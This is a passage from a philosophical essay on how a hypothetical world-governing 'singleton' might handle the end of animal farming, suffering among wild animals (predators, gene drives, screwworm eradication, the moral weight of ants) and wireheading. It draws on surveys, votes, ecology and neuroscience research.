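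Britain's payment to slave owners is a precedent because it helped get abolition through a Parliament in which they and their allies had great influence. A singleton has no such Parliament to win over, so it can't justify paying people to stop doing wrong on those grounds. It can still argue that farmers broke no law, borrowed money in good faith and would otherwise bear nearly the whole cost of a change in everybody's morals. That is a reason to pay off a chicken farmer's debts and support slaughterhouse workers while they find other work. It is a much weaker reason to pay a rich company the market price of its pigs, which would treat the pigs as rightful property while denying that they are. The British scheme also suggests looking after the victims first. The singleton would be wise to count the animals before announcing any payment per head, because otherwise farmers would have good reason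 to breed more.

Substitutes avoid most of this. Cultivated meat is made of animal cells grown outside the animal. The United States approved the sale of cultivated chicken in June 2023, and two restaurants briefly served it (Fortune, 2024). As of April 2026, nobody was producing cultivated meat for sale in the country, according to a legislative tracker cited in Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*. A singleton might offer something identical to meat at a lower price, and most farms would then close without being ordered to.

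But if the substitute took five years to develop and distribute, farms would kill about 440 billion more land animals at the 2024 rate. Relying on substitutes alone seems reasonable only if they are nearly ready. Otherwise the singleton could close the worst farms first, such as those that keep hens in cages, and exempt people who have nothing else to eat until the substitute reaches them.

### People who want the original

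Even if no cook or chemist could tell a substitute from lamb, some people would still want meat from a lamb. Since the food is the same, they must care about where it came from, and the singleton has to ask whether that preference can justify killing an animal.

Necessity was the best excuse for much of the killing, and the substitute removes it. An Arctic hunter who would starve without seals has a strong case for killing them today, but a weaker one once he receives an equivalent food every day. He may answer that hunting also taught his children patience and tied the village together. That loss is real, but seals would be dying for benefits that go to the village.

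Religious reasons for killing animals vary. Jewish and Muslim dietary laws mostly govern how to slaughter animals for food, so a vegetarian can usually keep them. But some schools of Islamic law treat the sacrifice at Eid al-Adha as a duty for those who can afford it, while others only strongly recommend it. Animal sacrifice is also central to Santería, an Afro-Cuban religion. A singleton could offer these believers a sheep's body that had never developed a brain, but they might reasonably reply that it doesn't count as a sacrifice if the sheep has nothing to lose.

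In 1993 the United States Supreme Court struck down a Florida city's rules against animal sacrifice, largely because they targeted Santería and left most other killing of animals alone. A singleton could avoid that kind of unfairness by banning all slaughter. It is hypocritical to stop a priest from sacrificing a goat while millions of people eat slaughtered pigs. Once their meat is made without slaughter, the priest can no longer make that complaint, but he could still object that the ban destroys his religion and takes nothing from his neighbours.

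The strength of his complaint depends on which account of animals' moral status is correct. If Regan is right, no exemption is possible, since nobody would allow the sacrifice of a child because it mattered deeply to the worshippers. If animals' interests count but can be outweighed, the singleton might permit a few killings, provided the animals had lived well and died without pain. I would not extend the same exemption to a diner who simply likes knowing that his steak came from an animal.

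### What votes and surveys can show

In September 2022 the Swiss voted on an initiative to ban factory farming. The Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative* explains that all farms and imported animal products would have had to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, an organic label. Farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office records 37.1% in favour on a turnout of 52.3%, so about 19% of the electorate voted yes. Early polls had shown a nearly even split, according to Food Ingredients First, a trade publication.

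The result is good evidence about what people will accept when a decision is real and both sides have campaigned. Most voters rejected a reform that would have kept meat on sale, so most of them are very unlikely to have secretly wanted to abolish animal farming. But the vote was about more than what animals deserve. The government warned of higher food prices and broken trade agreements, neither of which a singleton with a cheap substitute would have to worry about. The main dispute was whether Swiss law already protected animals well enough, which is partly a question of fact. In a post-mortem posted by Naoki Peter, of the group that launched the initiative, the campaign's co-leader Philipp Ryf also wondered whether fewer demands would have won more support.

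Surveys seem to point the other way. In the 2017 American survey, 49% of those with an opinion supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses, though only around 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2021) again found strong support in 2020. But repeating a question can't show that people understood it. When the researchers Norwood and Murray asked supporters of the slaughterhouse ban whether they had realised it would leave them without meat, 27% said no.

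In 2022, Rethink Priorities asked a more demanding question, which described a proposed law against slaughterhouses and gave an argument on each side. In one group of respondents, 20.4% supported the law. Support was 7.9% in another group, whose members also had to explain their answers, and 15.7% in a larger survey that also asked for explanations. The first two estimates are imprecise, so the difference between them may be mostly chance, but all three are far below 47%.

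The lower figures may not reflect people's considered wishes. Respondents were told, as part of the argument against the law, that existing practices are humane, and many people who learned how farms operate would dispute that. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* found that people who knew more about common practices opposed them more strongly. That doesn't prove that knowledge changes minds, since people who already dislike factory farming may be more likely to read about it. Still, a fair test would need to include accurate facts, opposing arguments, and information about what respondents could eat instead.

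People who buy meat may still sincerely support a ban, just as people can support a tax they wouldn't pay alone. One shopper who gives up cheap chicken makes the whole sacrifice and barely affects the industry, whereas a ban makes everybody stop together. Economists have found that many people vote to ban a kind of egg they buy. But answering a survey requires no sacrifice, so support for a ban there may express no more than a dislike of cruelty.

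Eight American states now restrict the sale or manufacture of cell-cultured protein, a substitute for farmed meat, according to RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States*, although some of the bans are temporary. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban, rejecting the claim that federal inspection law overrides it. The court was not judging whether the ban is wise.

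The leaders of ranchers' associations stood beside the governors of Florida and Alabama when they signed their bans on lab-grown meat, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so the laws partly reflect an industry's interests. But they are not obviously unpopular. In an experiment described in *How U.S. Voters Respond To Candidates Making Farmed Animal Policy Proposals*, candidates who backed a ban on "lab-grown meat" won an expected 54% of the vote in a two-person race. Since hardly anyone has tasted the product, neither the laws nor the experiment shows whether people would refuse a perfect version of it.

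They do reveal an objection that better flavour wouldn't remove. Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy* reported that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he was resisting "the global elite's plan to force the world to eat" cultivated meat or insects. No such plan existed, but a singleton that banned farming and supplied the replacement would be doing roughly what he described. People would be more likely to accept this if the singleton put the substitute on sale well before it banned anything, and let them discover that they liked it. But popular acceptance can't settle what animals are owed. A further problem is whether animals' own wishes should count in working out what everyone would want on reflection.

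### The animals left behind

If the singleton stopped slaughter but let farms keep breeding animals, the world would gain about 88 billion land animals a year, so almost any plan to end farming has to reduce breeding sharply. The harder decision is whether to let domesticated animals die out.

The legal scholar Gary Francione wants people to care for the domesticated animals that already exist and to breed no more of them, including pets. He thinks domestication itself is wrong because it produces animals that are bred to be compliant and that depend on people for food, company and permission to go outside. He and Anna Charlton, who keep rescued dogs, have written that they would not let the last two dogs in the world breed, even if every puppy were certain of a loving home. On this argument, nobody would be worse off, because a dog that never exists is not deprived of anything.

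Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka disagree in *Zoopolis* (2011). They propose to treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens, with rights to live where they are, receive medical care and have human representatives look after their interests in politics. Citizens may contribute as well as receive, so people could use wool from a sheep that needs shearing anyway, as long as they didn't exploit her. Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that the descendants of people taken to America as slaves were owed equal citizenship, and that it would have been wrong to respond to the original crime by trying to make them disappear. They also deny that dependence is degrading. Everyone depends on others at some time, and a good society helps dependent individuals make what choices they can.

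They seem to have the better argument about dependence. If living at the mercy of a stronger party were reason enough to have no descendants, humans under a singleton ought to stop having children. Dependence is dangerous because the stronger party can abuse it, and the remedy is to give the weaker party protections that the stronger can't withdraw at will.

Francione has a stronger case when an animal's own body makes a good life unlikely. Breeders have made meat chickens grow so fast that many become lame or suffer heart failure within weeks. Letting these birds reproduce freely would respect their liberty but produce chicks likely to suffer in the same way. The singleton could care for the living birds and breed no more of that strain, while keeping small flocks of hardier chickens whose lives are plainly worth living. It would still have to prevent some animals from mating or raising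 young, and Donaldson and Kymlicka would ask it to justify this by the animals' interests, not their keepers' convenience.

Extinction is also hard to reverse. A singleton that found Francione persuasive could freeze embryos from each breed before the last animals died, so that people could later choose to bring the breeds back without any animal living on a farm in the meantime.

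## Ending suffering among wild animals

Even if every farm closed, most of the world's animals would go on living and dying much as they do now. Philosophers call what animals endure from natural causes such as hunger, parasites, disease and predation "wild animal suffering". It has seldom been a political question, because no one is to blame for it and no one could stop it. A singleton might be able to stop it, so it would need some other reason to allow suffering like that of a fawn eaten alive by maggots.

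### A million eggs

The case for worrying about wild animals depends largely on how many of them die young. According to *Towards welfare biology* (Ng, 1995), which proposed a science of animal welfare, a starling typically lays four to six eggs at a time, an American lobster about 8,500 and a scallop about two million.

When a fish population stays roughly the same size, each pair only replaces itself. If a female lays a million eggs over her life, on average two of her offspring live long enough to breed and the other 999,998 die first. If three survived to breed, the population would grow by half in each generation and would be more than a million times larger after 35 generations. More food wouldn't change this for long, because the population would soon grow until the same proportion died before breeding.

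It is much harder to say how much they suffer. Most of the million may die as eggs, or as larvae too simple to feel anything. Suppose that a tenth of them live long enough to feel pain, and that the two survivors live ten years each. If each of the 100,000 suffers for one minute as it dies, the suffering adds up to about 69 days, compared with 20 years of adult life for the survivors. If each starves for a day, it adds up to 274 years. The number of deaths is the same either way, so we can't conclude from it alone that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment.

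### Whether suffering outweighs enjoyment

Ng tried to settle the matter with a model of how feelings evolve. He assumes that pleasure and pain exist because they motivate animals to do what helps them reproduce, and that producing either one uses energy. For a given amount of energy, natural selection should then favour the largest difference between how success and failure feel. Each extra unit of pleasure probably takes more energy than the one before, so moderate pleasure when eating and moderate pain when starving can produce the same difference as ecstasy when eating and mild pleasure when starving, with less energy.

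In Ng's model, *n* animals fail for each one that breeds. The successful animal gets enjoyment *E* from an amount of energy *x*, and each failed animal gets suffering *S* from an amount *y*. Natural selection maximises *E* + *S* while the total energy, *x* + *ny*, stays the same. At the maximum, *nE*′ = *S*′, where *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering produced by slightly more energy. Raising *y* by one unit uses *n* units of energy, because *n* animals suffer for each one that feels enjoyment. So where failure is common, each failure hurts less relative to how good success feels, which Ng calls a kind of fairness between species. He still concluded that the failed animals together suffer more than the successful one enjoys, which he named the Buddhist Premise.

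Groff and Ng (2019) withdrew that conclusion in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* after finding a mistake in the proof. If enjoyment and suffering both grow in proportion to energy raised to a power *k* between 0 and 1, so that returns diminish, then *E* = *n*^(*k*/(1 − *k*)) × *S*, where *n* is the number of failures for each success. The balance depends on whether *k* is above or below one half. For a species with 1,000 failures for each success, the model gives these results.

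| *k* | Enjoyment of one success, compared with the suffering of one failure | Totals for the species |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10 times | Suffering is 100 times enjoyment |
| 1/2 | 1,000 times | They are equal |
| 3/4 | 1 billion times | Enjoyment is 1 million times suffering |

Nobody has measured *k* for any animal. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve. On that curve, species with more intense experiences tend more towards suffering, while a higher failure rate can shift the balance either way. *How much do wild animals suffer?*, a post about the correction, says the new paper doesn't show that enjoyment predominates. In a talk on the paper, Groff left open the possibility that enjoyment predominates in some species.

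The table also gives reason to distrust the model. It is hard to believe that any fish enjoys life a billion times as much as another fish minds starving, and a modest change in an unknown exponent shouldn't be able to change the result from vast net suffering to vast net happiness. The model also treats every life as a complete success or a complete failure, so a larva that starves for a week counts the same as one that a herring swallows at once.

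A singleton could treat a particular disease in wild animals, or prefer a world with fewer early deaths, without knowing whether the animals' lives are good or bad overall. It would need to know that their lives are bad on balance before proposing to abolish wild animals altogether.

Ng made a more modest suggestion, which was to lower birth rates. Suppose each adult has ten young, of which three survive, and that a survivor's life is worth 2 units of welfare while an early death is worth −1. Total welfare is then 6 − 7, or −1. If each adult has five young and two survive, it is 4 − 3, or +1. These units are invented, but the idea doesn't depend much on them. In a simple model of competing species, Ng found that lower birth rates need not reduce the number of adults. If a fish laid ten eggs instead of a million and two still survived, there would be 999,990 fewer early deaths and as many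 adults as before. Ng agreed that tampering with ecosystems was much too dangerous with the science of 1995, and asked only for research.

### What to do about predators

Jeff McMahan argues in "The Meat Eaters" (2010) that if people could gradually bring about the extinction of carnivorous species without causing more harm than they prevented, they would have a moral reason to do it. He gives the example of the Siberian tiger, which is now so rare that its disappearance would hardly affect the region's ecology. If tigers were restored to their old range, countless other animals would die in terror for as long as the tigers flourished. McMahan accepts that a species may have some value of its own, but doubts that this value outweighs so much suffering.

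His condition about causing more harm is very hard to meet at present. Without wolves, deer may multiply until they strip the vegetation and starve, and a deer may well suffer more from weeks of hunger than from a wolf attack that lasts a few minutes.

David Pearce wants to abolish all involuntary suffering through biotechnology. In "Reprogramming Predators" (2009), he proposes either phasing out carnivores or genetically altering them so that they no longer hunt, with contraception to stop their former prey from overbreeding. His moral argument, in postings from HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), is that an ideally rational agent would weigh the preferences of every subject of experience impartially, and that the feeling of being at the centre of the world is an illusion that helps genes spread. If so, a wolf's desire for a meal must be weighed against a deer's desire to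 live, and the deer's is presumably stronger.

Martha Nussbaum thinks that justice means giving each animal a chance to live the kind of life characteristic of its species. Predation is a problem for this view because a tiger's characteristic life ends a gazelle's. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she points out that it makes no difference to the gazelle whether a tiger or a human kills it, and concludes that people should protect animals from one another where they can do so without causing greater harm. She also distinguishes a predator's need to use its abilities from a need to kill, giving the example of a zoo tiger that seemed satisfied with fighting a heavy ball on a rope. This is encouraging but weak evidence about wild tigers, which also have to eat and raise cubs.

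In *Wild Animal Ethics* (2020), Kyle Johannsen focuses more on small animals that have enormous numbers of young than on predators such as tigers. He argues that people have a collective duty to help these animals, and thinks gene editing is promising because there are too many of them to treat individually. For now he supports research rather than releasing edited animals. His focus seems the better one if numbers matter at all, since removing every large predator would not help the young of animals that lay a million eggs.

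### Ways of changing a wild population

Wardens already use some fairly gentle methods. They fire contraceptive darts at wild horses and elephants, and several European countries got rid of rabies in foxes by scattering vaccine bait. But a vaccine that saves foxes from a horrible death also leaves more of them competing for the same food, so a singleton that vaccinated animals on a large scale would often have to provide contraception too. It could not use darts to do this for fish that live in large shoals, such as herring.

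A gene drive could reach the herring. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If *q* is the share of ordinary gene copies in one generation, an ideal drive reduces it to *q*² in the next, because only an animal with two ordinary copies can pass one on. If a singleton releases enough carriers to make up 1% of a population, the ordinary share falls from 99% to about 28% after seven generations and to 0.6% after nine. Without the drive, a gene that gave no advantage would stay at about 1%.

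The gene drive could make nearly all offspring male so that the population collapses, or it could reduce the number of eggs or the capacity for pain. Natural selection would work against smaller families, because a mutant that went back to laying a million eggs would leave more descendants than neighbours that laid ten. Ng's finding about birth rates doesn't cover such mutants. Selection would also work against painlessness, since an animal that doesn't notice injuries is likely to die of them. A singleton that reduced egg numbers or pain would have to keep finding and correcting mutants for as long as the species existed.

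Redesigning a carnivore would be still more drastic. A wolf that lived on grass would need different teeth, a different gut and different instincts, and at some point it would be more accurate to say that wolves had died out and been replaced by another animal. Pearce's two options are therefore more alike than they sound. Either could be gentle to the wolves alive today, which could live out their lives on cultivated meat and have no wolf pups. But most predators are fish, spiders and insect larvae. Many of them eat prey not much smaller than themselves, so removing predators from the sea would remove most of the animals large enough to see.

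### Ignorance and side effects

Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves argued in "Wild Animal Suffering Is Intractable" (2018) that people should not attempt large interventions, because ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict whether they would reduce or increase suffering. This is a good objection to having human governments carry out nearly anything proposed in the previous few paragraphs.

Great power considerably weakens the objection that intervening might do more harm than good. A singleton could try a change on one remote island, track every animal there for decades and restore the old population if things went badly. It could feed the deer while it worked out what to do about the wolves. A person with unlimited power could presumably repair any damage instantly, but even a singleton bound by the laws of physics could run such trials on many islands.

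A singleton could learn from an island trial whether the trout survive, but not whether being a trout is pleasant. If it misunderstood which animals feel pain, it could run a stable ecosystem full of misery. A small trial also can't show how a change would affect the whole planet. These are reasons to start small and go slowly, but they don't mean the singleton should never start.

### Wildness and self-rule

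In 1983 a bison fell through the ice of a river in Yellowstone National Park. Snowmobilers tried to pull it out and failed, and the park's policy was to let nature take its course. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston defended that policy. He thinks the compassion we owe a drowning person is out of place with a wild bison, because wild nature has value apart from the comfort of its members. Cougars made deer fast and alert over millions of years, so someone who admires deer has reason to value the process that produced them, including the cougars.

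The objection that intervention destroys wildness grows stronger as the intervener becomes more powerful. If wildness means that nobody is in charge, a park where a singleton prevents every drowning has no wildness left, however natural it looks, while less capable managers would leave some unintentionally.

The bison does all the suffering for a value that only people appreciate. Rolston's distinction between nature and human culture may explain why people owe a drowning child more than they owe a bison, but it doesn't explain why the bison's death is worth allowing when saving it would take no effort. Wildness might justify leaving some large areas alone, but it is hard to see why it would require keeping every parasite in every forest. Even leaving those areas alone would be hard to justify to an animal living in one, if it could understand the explanation.

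In *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat wild animals as sovereign communities with a right to their territory and to freedom from outside rule. They allow outsiders to help in ways that leave a community's way of life intact, for example after a natural disaster. But they regard predation and winter food shortages as ordinary risks that wild animals are competent to handle, and they think a power that abolished those risks would turn the wild into a zoo.

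The philosopher Oscar Horta replied that a human country in which nearly every child starved would be a failed state, and that nobody would cite its sovereignty as a reason to withhold food. Donaldson and Kymlicka's appeal to sovereignty is fairly convincing for elephants, which live in groups and learn from their elders where to find water. It is much less convincing for cod, which release their eggs and leave. Cod also lose vastly more young than elephants do, so the appeal is weakest for the species that lose the most.

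Still, their objection to permanent management applies whatever the species. If wolves make choices of the relevant sort, a singleton that controlled every wolf's fertility would dominate them by Pettit's test for human beings, even if it did so kindly. The singleton can't remove this objection by becoming more capable, but it can weaken it by preferring help that ends, such as getting rid of a disease, to permanent help.

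### Twenty quadrillion ants

If small animals have moral claims, their combined interests could outweigh everyone else's. Biologists estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or 2.4 million per person, so the answer depends on how much one ant counts.

| How to weigh an ant against a human being | Weight of one ant | All ants compared with all humans |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 2.4 million times |
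| By the logarithm of the number of connections in the brain | 8/14 | 1.4 million times |
| In proportion to the number of connections | 1 in 1 million | 2.4 times |
| In proportion to the resources each one needs | 1 in 10 million | About a quarter |

The table uses rough figures of 100 million connections for an ant and 100 trillion for a human. Only the last row keeps human interests comfortably ahead, which seems to be the main reason to choose it. Needing more food doesn't make someone matter more. Doubt about whether ants feel anything doesn't solve the problem either, because even if there is only a 1% chance that an ant counts equally with a person, ants outweigh humanity 24,000 times over in expectation. There are also hundreds of quintillions of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms, and one well-studied nematode species has just 302 neurons.

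Ng argues that consciousness must have evolved by influencing choices, so a species whose behaviour is completely fixed won't be conscious and can be excluded. But an automatic action doesn't show that all of an animal's behaviour is fixed. A goose that starts rolling a stray egg back to the nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away. Ng himself used to reach for the choke of his car when he had just seen that it was already in. Insects have also turned out to be more flexible than people once thought. In an experiment published in 2022, bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls around for no reward.

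A different approach is to deny that small claims add up to large ones. One instead compares the individuals who would lose most under each policy, so a person's life outweighs the mild discomfort of any number of ants. But this goes too far if ants can suffer badly, because one person's broken leg would also outweigh the agony of a quadrillion ants.

Part of the problem disappears if only existing animals have claims. The food that supports one person could support millions of ants, so someone who wanted the most total happiness might replace cities with anthills. But ants that never exist are not deprived of anything, as Francione said of dogs, so the singleton wouldn't wrong them by keeping the cities. The claims of existing ants are harder to dismiss, and the best policy may be to guarantee people a decent life first and then use what is left to help insects.

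This looks self-serving when people propose it, but they would have a reason to be cautious about the alternative. If brain connections determined how much someone mattered, a singleton with a million times as many connections as a human could count its own interests as equal to those of a large city.

### The New World screwworm

People have removed one cause of wild animal suffering, the New World screwworm, from most of a continent, though mainly to protect cattle. The screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh, and the wound grows and often becomes infected. Without treatment the animal can die.

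The remedy was to breed enormous numbers of the fly in factories, sterilize the pupae with radiation, and release the adults from aircraft over infested land. Wild females that mate with sterile males have no offspring, so the population shrinks. Workers dye the sterile pupae green to tell them from wild flies, according to a photo caption in KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) dates eradication from the United States to 1966, but the country recorded 95,000 cases in 1972, according to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*. The campaign later cleared Mexico and Central America, and continuing releases of sterile flies in Panama kept the screwworm to the south.

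The barrier failed. Cases surged in Panama in 2023, and the fly spread through Central America and Mexico and reached Texas in June 2026. AgriNews' *Screwworm fly detected in Texas* (2026) reported that it was only the third time in decades that the fly had appeared in the United States. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization blames several factors, including increased movement of animals, illegal trade in livestock, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance.

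By 29 November 2026 the United States had confirmed 191 New World screwworm infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them that month. Only two were in wild animals, both elk, but this count is a poor guide to how many wild animals have the parasite, since ranchers inspect their calves and hardly anyone inspects deer. An entomologist told Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) that the summer's heat and drought had been too much for the flies, which recovered when the weather cooled. The quiet summer had made the campaign against them look successful. Factories in Panama and Mexico produce about 200 million sterile flies a week, too few for the area now affected, so officials moved some releases from Texas to the states further west and then found more cases in South Texas. A Texas factory with a planned output of 300 million a week should open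 in April 2027. Until then, much depends on how cold the winter is. Arizona's state veterinarian says in KJZZ's *As New World screwworm spreads, Arizona's weather is playing a role* (2026) that killing the flies and maggots takes about 72 hours below roughly 48 degrees Fahrenheit (9°C).

Some people want to eradicate the screwworm completely. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) considers whether anyone may deliberately wipe out a species. The screwworm survives across most of South America, where releasing sterile flies everywhere would probably be too expensive. Researchers have developed a strain whose females survive only if their food contains the antibiotic tetracycline, so a factory can raise only males by leaving it out. Sterilising males takes less radiation than sterilising females, so males raised alone stay fitter,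 and with no sterile females released alongside them, they can mate only with wild ones. Releasing these males unsterilised would be even more effective, because they would pass on the gene that kills females. A gene drive could carry that gene through many generations, but it would need further research.

Most of the group found the case for making screwworms completely extinct compelling. Screwworms cause great suffering, removing them from North and Central America did no known serious ecological damage, and their recent resurgence suggests that anything short of extinction won't last. The species may still have some value just by being a species, but the group notes that this idea is highly contested. The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* adds that economic interest alone would not be enough to justify extinction.

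The group was much more reluctant to exterminate other species. Malaria kills over half a million people a year, but people can eliminate the parasite without exterminating the mosquitoes that carry it. A gene drive against rats on islands would be kinder than poison, but the group rejected it if there was more than a negligible chance that it would wipe out rats everywhere. Kaebnick compares the right approach to a court deciding a hard case narrowly to avoid setting a broad precedent. But keeping the precedent narrow is difficult. If a calf's pain is a reason to exterminate a fly, a deer's pain is some reason to phase out wolves. The case for treating wolves differently has to rest on their ecological role and on what they themselves stand to lose.

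Nobody can ask the deer or the flies for consent. A representative could speak for the deer with some confidence, because a maggot infestation doesn't benefit a deer in any way. A representative for the flies could point out that sterile mating doesn't hurt any wild fly. But it requires factories that produce 200 million flies a week, which is more than 10 billion a year. Anyone who thinks a fly counts as much as a cow would have to object to this production far more than to the 191 infestations, and would have another reason to prefer a gene drive, which needs far fewer flies.

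For a local extinction, Kaebnick and colleagues give most weight to the views of the people who live there, and a primary role to Indigenous peoples on their own land. They are less sure who should decide on a complete extinction, since people far away also have some stake in which species exist. A summary of the work from Texas A&M (2025) lists the involvement of affected communities among the conditions for an extinction. A singleton could eliminate the parasite from South America without asking anybody, but it would have no need to rush, since it could treat infested animals and strengthen the barrier while the people concerned decided.

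The outbreak also shows a drawback of reversibility. Because the earlier campaign cleared only part of the fly's range, later generations could still change their minds, but the fly could also come back. Complete extinction would end the need for a barrier, but would be much harder to undo. The definition in the *Science* paper counts a species as fully extinct even if people still keep it in captivity, so a singleton could clear the fly from the wild and keep a small colony or frozen embryos in case the ecologists had missed something.

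Kaebnick and colleagues mention that screwworm flies may help to keep deer numbers down. If a singleton eradicated the flies, more fawns would escape the maggots, but if those fawns couldn't find enough to eat, some deaths from infected wounds would be replaced by deaths from hunger. That may still be an improvement, but the singleton would have to monitor the herds for some years to find out, and have contraceptives ready for the deer in case it wasn't.

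## Allowing, restricting or supplying unlimited pleasure

Besides removing bad things such as parasites, a singleton could try to add something good by giving people as much pleasure as they can feel. Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain or mind, without the activities that normally cause it. A wirehead might feel as if she had just fallen in love while lying alone in a dark room. A singleton could forbid wireheading, allow it, or supply it on an enormous scale. The choice depends partly on whether wireheading really makes anyone happy.

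### Rats and patients who kept pressing

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) found that rats would press a lever when the only reward was a brief electric current from an electrode in the brain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that pressing the lever delivered the current for the first three hours but not for the next half hour. If a rat pressed much more often in the first period than in the second, the current was acting as a reward. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed frequently for long periods. At some other sites the rats avoided the current, and at many it made no difference.

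HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces Olds's 1956 account of a rat that had gone 24 hours without food. Both arms of a T-shaped platform held food, but the rat received an electric current halfway along the right arm, where it stopped every time without reaching the food. According to a Macmillan textbook caption, some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

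Something similar has happened to at least one person. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. She sometimes begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back (case report quoted in Mind Hacks, *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, 2008).

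One patient's case shows that someone can use a device constantly while also wanting to be free of it, so a singleton couldn't treat constant use as proof of approval. We can't tell from a single case how common this would be.

### Wanting without liking

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. The usual explanation of the lever-pressing, that the current felt wonderful, treated the two as one process. "Wanting" is an urge that makes a reward attractive and hard to ignore, and it depends heavily on dopamine. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward. They normally occur together, but either can occur without the other. Both also differ from a considered desire, such as the desire to give up smoking, so an addict can feel a powerful urge for a drug she has decided she doesn't want.

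Researchers can measure liking in a rat by putting sugar water in its mouth and watching its face, since rats stick out their tongues rhythmically at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used this test in 1991 on rats with electrodes that made them eat at least four times as much as normal. The current didn't make the rats show more enjoyment of sweetness, and if anything they showed more disgust.

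The human evidence is similar, but there is less of it. In a trial of electrodes for depression, one patient noticed nothing when his doctors switched on the current, but said that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and planned to go. He went the next day. An earlier, notorious patient, known as B-19, pressed his button some 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when it ended, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. His psychiatrist, Robert Heath, who was also trying to change the man's sexual orientation, reported that B-19 felt pleasure and goodwill, but Heath had reason to want a success. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early report on two patients, had already found that people would press the button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

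None of this shows that electrical brain stimulation can't produce pleasure. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, seven of the 18 patients interviewed had spells of elation that lasted about two days after a change in their stimulation settings. Most enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer, though two found them a bit too much. Liking also seems to have its own chemistry. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018), volunteers given a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors got less pleasure from erotic pictures. Their brains also responded less when the pictures appeared, but no less while they waited for them.

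A singleton could presumably learn to produce liking rather than wanting, but it would need a good test of which one it had produced. It couldn't rely on people asking for more, because a device that produced only craving would make them ask just as insistently.

### What makes a life go well

Suppose the singleton gets the neuroscience right and the pleasure is real. Whether wireheading is good for people then depends on what welfare is.

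Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. On this theory, a perfect wirehead has about the best life possible. Hedonism is one of several mental-state theories, which hold that nothing can be good or bad for people unless it affects how their lives feel from the inside. Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, whether or not she notices. If she wants her children to flourish, their misery is bad for her even if she dies believing they are fine. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whatever they feel or want. A wirehead has pleasure but lacks most of the other things on the list.

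A simple desire theory, on which welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, has trouble with desires that bring no pleasure when satisfied. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines someone who offers to inject you with an addictive drug. It gives no pleasure, but you will wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, and you will always have plenty. The simple theory implies that the injection would greatly improve your life, which is very hard to believe. Parfit thought a better version would count only desires about how one's life as a whole should go. Most people don't want a life of addiction, so on this version the injection would not improve their lives.

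Hedonists have sometimes tried to keep wireheading out of the best life by ranking pleasures. Mill held that intellectual pleasures are higher in quality than bodily ones, and that no amount of the lower kind could replace them. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* compares this view with what is known about the brain. If the same brain circuit makes every enjoyable experience enjoyable, Mill's ranking is harder to defend, because a poem and a beer then give the same kind of pleasure. Current research suggests that the circuits are shared, though much of the evidence is still missing. If they are shared, a singleton could supply the enjoyment of poetry to people who have never read any.

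### The experience machine

Robert Nozick, whose minimal state the night watchman resembles, also devised the best-known argument against hedonism. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A user would feel as if she were writing a great novel or making friends while she floated in a tank. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, she enters for life, forgets that she has done so, and needn't stay outside to help other people because they can have machines too. Nozick thought most people would refuse because they want to *do* things and be in touch with reality, as well as have the feelings that normally go with this. If so, more matters in a life than how it feels.

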